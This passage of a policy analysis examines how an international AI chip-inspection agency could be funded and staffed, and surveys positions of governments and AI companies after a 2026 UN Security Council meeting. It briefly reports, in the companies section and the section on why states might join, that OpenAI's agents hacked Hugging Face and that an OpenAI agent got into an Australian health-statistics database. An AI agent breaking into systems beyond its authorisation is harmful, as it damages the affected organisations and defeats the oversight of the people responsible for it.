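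Governments spend far less on overseeing AI than companies spend on building it. CAISI has about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, part of it from a temporary loan. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs $26 million to do a minimal version of its job and $84 million to do everything in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The administration has asked Congress to give CAISI $27 million for 2027. The high-limit agency would cost 17 times CAISI's 2026 budget and three times the $84 million estimate. If the United States spent as large a share of its government budget on testing AI as Britain does, CAISI would get $850 million a year, more than three times the cost of the high-limit agency.

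BIS is a closer comparison because it already inspects exports. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* describes BIS as having fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million a year to cover hundreds of kinds of technology. The administration has since requested $450 million for 2027, though Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not be enough. According to Grunewald, BIS makes about 1,500 checks on foreign buyers a year and has one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australasia. The high-limit agency would make more than twice as many visits for AI chips alone.

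The United States could therefore easily afford its share of a high-limit agency, but its spending so far suggests that Congress might not want to pay for it.

### Assessed contributions

Under Article III of the ISIA draft, the Executive Council would set a minimum and a maximum for members' assessed contributions. If the United States and China together owed 45 percent, as they do at the IAEA, they would pay about $117 million under the high limit and $1 billion under the low one.

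Assessed contributions from member states would best protect the agency's independence from industry, because no company would pay the inspectors. But this income can be unreliable, because states sometimes pay late, as they have at the IAEA and the OPCW. Countries with hardly any AI chips would also have to contribute, and they may ask for a discount like the one poorer countries received on nuclear inspections.

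Article III also allows voluntary contributions, but only for safety research and helping members use AI safely. This restriction would keep donors from influencing inspections, but it would also stop them from covering shortfalls in the inspection budget when members failed to pay.

### A levy on chips

Spreading the agency's budget over the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 gives the levy per H100-equivalent:

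High limit: $259 million ÷ 20.2 million ≈ $13 a year

Low limit: $2,267 million ÷ 20.2 million ≈ $112 a year

These sums are about 0.04 and 0.4 percent of the price of an H100. The stock of chips has probably doubled since then, which would halve both percentages.

The easiest levy to collect would be a single payment when a chip is sold, because a few companies sell nearly all of them and could pay as they entered each chip in the register. But the income would fall with sales, so a treaty that capped chip production would cut its inspectors' funding while they still had millions of older chips to check. The agency would also have a conflict of interest when advising members on how low to set the cap, because it would earn more from higher sales.

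A yearly charge on every registered chip would bring in steadier revenue, since owners keep their chips for several years. The charge would give owners a reason to leave chips off the register, but $13 is small compared with the penalties for hiding one.

Either levy would make the agency depend heavily on the United States. Seven American companies own about 78 percent of the world's AI compute, so under a yearly charge they would pay roughly $200 million of the $259 million. Congress could cut off most of the agency's income by repealing one law. Under the IAEA's scale, by contrast, countries other than the United States and China would pay more than half of the bill.

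### Fees from operators

Grunewald's auditors would charge the companies they inspect, so the number of inspections could grow with the industry without new public money. But a company might choose a lenient auditor. BIS would guard against this by approving each audit plan in advance and penalising auditors who failed to follow it. A treaty agency could go further by collecting the fees itself and deciding which inspectors to send.

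If every site paid the same fee, it would be about $259,000 a year under the high limit and $227,000 under the low one. An owner of 10,000 H100s, worth about $310 million, would pay less than 0.1 percent of their value each year, while an owner of 100 H100s, worth $3.1 million, would pay 7 percent. Many small owners would move their chips into a shared data centre to avoid the fee. This would help the inspectors, but a university that wanted to keep its own machines would see the fee as a penalty. A fee per chip would be fairer, although large companies would then subsidise the inspection of small ones.

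Income from fees would be fairly stable as long as the data centres stayed open. Charging armies and intelligence services would work badly, because a government that objected to an inspection could refuse to pay for it.

Assessed contributions are still the best way to fund routine inspections, because they keep inspectors more independent of the companies they check than voluntary gifts or the other options would. A levy would be more useful for building a reserve. A one-time levy of $13 per H100-equivalent would cover the high-limit agency's costs for a year, so inspections would continue even if dues arrived late.

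### Hiring experts on public salaries

The Institute for Progress bases its figure of $350,000 per post on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary US federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It expects CAISI to need special pay rules to attract senior researchers, who can earn more in industry. CBO estimates that H.R. 7003, a bill that would let BIS hire up to 25 experts, would cost about $10 million in a typical year, or $400,000 per expert, including the cost of writing some reports for Congress.

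Most chip inspectors could be well-trained technicians rather than AI researchers, because their work would be counting chips, reading their identities and checking seals. The agency would also need scarcer specialists to recognise tampered chips, design secure monitoring equipment and judge whether logs of training runs were plausible. Employing 50 of them at $700,000 each instead of $350,000 would cost an extra $17.5 million, or 7 percent of the high-limit budget. Members could afford that, but they might object to paying these specialists far more than their own officials earn.

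CAISI could also borrow staff from other government agencies, though the Institute for Progress considers this a stopgap. The institute supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and charities could help pay for fellowships and other projects. Neither idea suits an inspectorate well, because staff on loan from a government may put that government's interests first, and fellows funded by AI companies might inspect companies that later hire them.

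The low-limit agency would find it harder to recruit enough inspectors than to pay them. It would need 200 times as many as the 18 the IAEA planned to reassign for the 2015 Iran deal, and it would have no other offices to transfer them from. It could gain time to train the rest of its inspectors by starting with the largest data centres, which need the fewest inspectors per unit of compute.

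## What governments and companies have said about such an agency

Even with secure funding, an agency would need members, above all the United States and China. The United States rejects international oversight of AI, and China has supported it only in general terms. In the autumn of 2026, many other governments and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for international action. They mostly asked for talks, common tests and incident reports, which don't require a government to let foreign inspectors count its chips.

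### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That same week, France, which held the Security Council's presidency, convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

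The table sorts the positions that leaders took at that meeting and over the following two months.

| | Talks | Common tests or standards | Limits on AI development | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | An incident channel with China | None reported | Opposed | Opposed to global oversight |
| China | Mainly through the UN | Coordinated technical standards | A widely agreed framework, no figures | Not opposed to oversight within the UN |
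| Russia | Between governments, by consensus | None reported | For each state to decide | For each state to decide |
| France | Through the UN | None reported | Common rules, no figures | Stronger safeguards, no inspectorate named |
| Britain | Through the G20 | One set of global standards | Humans must keep control | Independent experts check developers |
| UN Secretary-General | Through the UN | Common ways to evaluate and verify risks | Agreed safety measures, no figures | Independent oversight |
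| OpenAI | Cooperation between rival states | Standards for measuring abilities and risks | No system without strong evidence of safety | Incident reporting |
| Anthropic | Narrow agreements open to all | Common tests for misuse and loss of control | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Systems to verify commitments |

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He argued that concerns about control did not justify pausing AI development or building a new global structure to constrain it (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). The day before, President Trump had called international oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

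This policy dates back to at least September 2025, when Kratsios said at a Council debate that the United States would "totally reject" centralised control by international bodies (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, offered the Pax Silica countries "innovation sovereignty" instead of a global framework (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

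The United States objects mainly to global bodies, so it might accept a two-country deal in which American and Chinese inspectors check each other's sites. But Trump told the General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth" in AI. A shared chip register with no cap on training would be easier to reconcile with that than any of the treaties MIRI has drafted.

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. He called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for a global framework with broad support to be agreed soon, according to Xinhua's *China Calls for AI That Benefits Humanity* (2026, in Chinese). He also condemned exclusive groups that force countries to choose sides. These statements don't commit China to admitting inspectors, and a framework that needs broad support is unlikely to start with inspections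 of Chinese chip factories.

The two governments' preferences also suit different institutions. China's suit a body open to every country, which the United States rejects. A bilateral commission would be easier for the United States to accept, but it would exclude the developing countries that China says deserve a greater voice.

France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment with the dawn of the atomic age and said the world must regulate AI as it had regulated the atom. He urged states to write common rules within the UN and strengthen safeguards (Shang and Tan, 2026, *Security Council Discusses AI Development and Security Risks*, in Chinese). Russia's deputy ambassador replied that each state should decide its own controls and that talks should proceed by consensus, which would let any one government block an inspectorate.

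Britain plans to work through the G20, a group of large economies that it will chair in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, under which independent experts could check that developers were managing risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute will draft standards and offer its expertise to other countries. Its experts could help staff a treaty agency, but the compact as described covers checks on companies' safety practices, not on whether a government had hidden chips.

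Before the General Assembly opened, more than 20 leaders, most of them European, urged binding safety measures for advanced AI. Neither the United States nor China supported them. An agreement without those two countries would leave most of the world's chips unregistered.

### What the companies asked for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came closest to proposing treaty verification. He asked for systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Borenstein and Peltz describe his request more narrowly, as a way to verify what models can do. The difference matters because testing a model's abilities requires access to the model, while enforcing a limit on training requires access to the chips. An agency could be good at one of these tasks without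 having the legal right to do the other.

OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can monitor them and keep them safe. Somebody would have to judge that evidence, but the measures he proposed were common standards, rapid incident reporting and secure channels for sharing information about threats. He also urged rival countries to cooperate as they had on earlier powerful technologies (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

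Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, called the dangers "real and imminent". He wanted a shared definition of AI incidents, a system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked companies to share complete records of what their agents do. He also called for wider use of open-source AI so that a few companies or countries would not control AI. Shared records would help investigators after an incident, but more published models would make MIRI's treaty harder to enforce.

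In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such an effort could fund trials of the meters and location checks that an agency would need. In September, Amodei asked companies to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators complete access. Altman and Elon Musk supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the fears overblown.

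The companies all have commercial interests in the outcome. Nvidia would lose sales if a treaty capped chip production. A leading AI company would lose less if every competitor also had to slow down than if it slowed down alone, so it has a reason to prefer international rules even if it also believes its own warnings.

### The US–China incident channel

On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. According to Stanciuc (*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026), he presented this as a communication channel rather than a treaty. By the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set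 up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

The published terms included no inspections, shared chip register or training limit. A notification channel depends on each government to report its own incidents, so it helps when both want to prevent a misunderstanding but does little to expose deliberate cheating. If either government began asking for evidence behind a report, the two would have to agree on what evidence to share, which could be a modest start on verification.

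The nuclear precedent suggests this could take a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in 1963, but their inspectors did not begin visiting each other's missile sites under the INF Treaty until 1988.

The American negotiators also kept export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment out of the September talks. Stanciuc says Beijing has wanted to reopen this issue more consistently than any other. China is unlikely to open its chip factories to inspectors while the controls remain outside the negotiations.

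### Guterres's one-year deadline

On 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

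The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The three industries offer quite different models for an agency. National regulators approve aircraft and medicines, even where they follow international standards. Of the three, only nuclear energy has an international inspectorate that routinely checks plants for treaty violations.

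A year might be enough to agree on common tests, but it would be a very short time to set up an inspectorate. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA was not established until July 1957.

The deadline also falls after Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026. In September a candidate to succeed him called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). That could mean anything from a ban on certain systems to full inspections. A Secretary-General can press governments to negotiate but cannot give inspectors a right of entry. Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate for the post.

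China has promoted its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Fu calls it the first intergovernmental organisation for AI and has invited more countries to join. It could help governments cooperate on standards and training, but Fu does not describe it as having inspectors. The United States would probably distrust an inspectorate based there for the same reason that China would distrust one run by Pax Silica.

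### Why a government might join or refuse

The main attraction for a leading AI power would be its rival's restraint. Suppose a government values restraint by both sides at R, compared with continuing the race, and would lose L if it kept the treaty while its rival secretly broke it. If q is the chance that the rival cheats without being caught in time, joining is better on average when:

q < R ÷ (R + L)

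If the loss from being cheated would be nine times the gain from mutual restraint, a government should join only if it puts the chance of being cheated below 10 percent. Better inspections lower that chance, which is why advocates put so much effort into them. But no inspection system can persuade a government to join if it sees no benefit in restraint. Trump has called the existential threat from AI a "hoax", so on his stated view the obstacle is the lack of a reason for restraint rather than weak verification. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with even Xi's position.

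Countries without leading AI companies would benefit from restraint in AI development but can't contribute much of it themselves. They have reason to worry about other countries' systems. The Center on International Cooperation notes that on the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into an official database of health statistics. Joining an agency might give such countries information and a vote that they currently lack.

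They may care more about access to chips. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of AI chips, paid for by governments, companies and charities, to give every country a basic amount of compute. A treaty could offer its members access to these pools. At the mid-2025 price, the chips for one pool of 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million, more than the estimated yearly budget of an agency enforcing a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. A pool would be easy to inspect because all its chips would be in a few known buildings.

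China also cares about access. On 24 November Fu defended every country's right to use technology for peaceful purposes and criticised "technological barriers" (Xinhua, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*, 2026). The NPT contains a similar right for nuclear energy. Fu also opposed using a technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty, so China might find inspections acceptable if they came with more chips, but intrusive if they were a condition for keeping the chips it already had.

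The United States has little need for a promise of access to chips, because most of them are already in the country. It would have to reveal far more compute than it got to see in Chinese factories and data centres, and put its companies' trade secrets at risk. The exchange makes sense for the US government mainly if it fears an uncontrolled race more than it values its lead.

Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy thinks an IAEA for AI is unlikely and verification is "practically impossible", according to Lenta.ru's *Prospects for an AI Counterpart to the IAEA Assessed* (2026, in Russian). He cites the secrecy of advanced projects, the huge number of users, and the speed at which AI spreads into other products, many of which have both civilian and military uses.

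Kozyulin was discussing a comprehensive ban on AI, and his objections to that are good. They are weaker against a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on training, because an inspector looking for a training run on 120,000 H100s can ignore phone apps that run finished models. His objection about secrecy is the hardest to answer, especially for classified military clusters.

### How states came to accept nuclear inspections

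In return for giving up the option of a bomb, countries got access to reactors and a promise in the NPT that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament in good faith. Many of these countries were already under American or Soviet protection. Suppliers had made inspections a condition of many reactor and fuel sales since the 1950s, so a country that wanted nuclear power often had to accept some checks even before the treaty. Chip suppliers could apply similar pressure now, though it would work poorly on a country that makes its own chips.

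Fear of industrial espionage nearly prevented the arrangement. In the 1960s, West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries objected that inspections would burden their nuclear companies but not their American and British competitors. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect American nuclear facilities, except those with direct national security significance, and Britain made a similar offer. The inspections were meant to show that the United States would accept the same inconvenience it was asking of others. They had little value for detecting an American bomb programme, because the United States was allowed to have one.

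An AI treaty would require a much larger concession than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their weapons while asking most other countries to do without, because it would limit the two leading powers, the United States and China. A voluntary offer to open some civilian data centres to inspectors, with the armed forces exempt, might reassure Brazil or Germany, but China could not use it to check whether the United States was keeping to a training limit.

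Reluctant powers also took a long time to join the NPT. West Germany ratified it in 1975 and Japan in 1976, while China and France stayed out until 1992, 22 years after it took effect. The NPT could work without China because the treaty's immediate purpose was to stop new countries from getting the bomb. If either leading power stayed out of an AI treaty for even a few years, the treaty would fail to restrain the developer that the other power worried about most.

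### Who both sides might trust to inspect

The Lowy Institute commentary *AI needs trust*, published in September, argues that Australia should help to build AI verification because it has no frontier models of its own. An inspector from a country with leading laboratories might treat them leniently or use a visit to steal a rival's methods, and Australian inspectors would have less reason to do either. Australia's government has not adopted the proposal.

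Australia has experience in verifying treaties. It hosts 21 of the facilities in the test-ban treaty's monitoring network, the third most of any country, and has an office that handles nuclear and chemical verification. Australia's AI Safety Institute, announced in December 2025, has A$29.9 million over four years but no explicit mandate for verification. The commentary recommends that the office and the institute run a joint research programme, with trials of monitoring equipment, such as power meters, in some of the country's 160 data centres.

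The commentary concedes that Australia's alliance with the United States would make it hard for China to regard Australian inspectors as neutral. Teams that combine Australians with inspectors from a country with closer ties to China might help, but members who distrusted each other could struggle to agree on their findings.

Australia's best-known success in this field, the test-ban treaty, was also incomplete. A single country could block the treaty in the consensus-based talks of 1996, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. But adoption did not bind any country. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and many opponents doubted that inspectors could detect small tests. A middle power could likewise write an AI treaty, test the equipment and train the inspectors, but the United States and China would still have to admit the inspectors.
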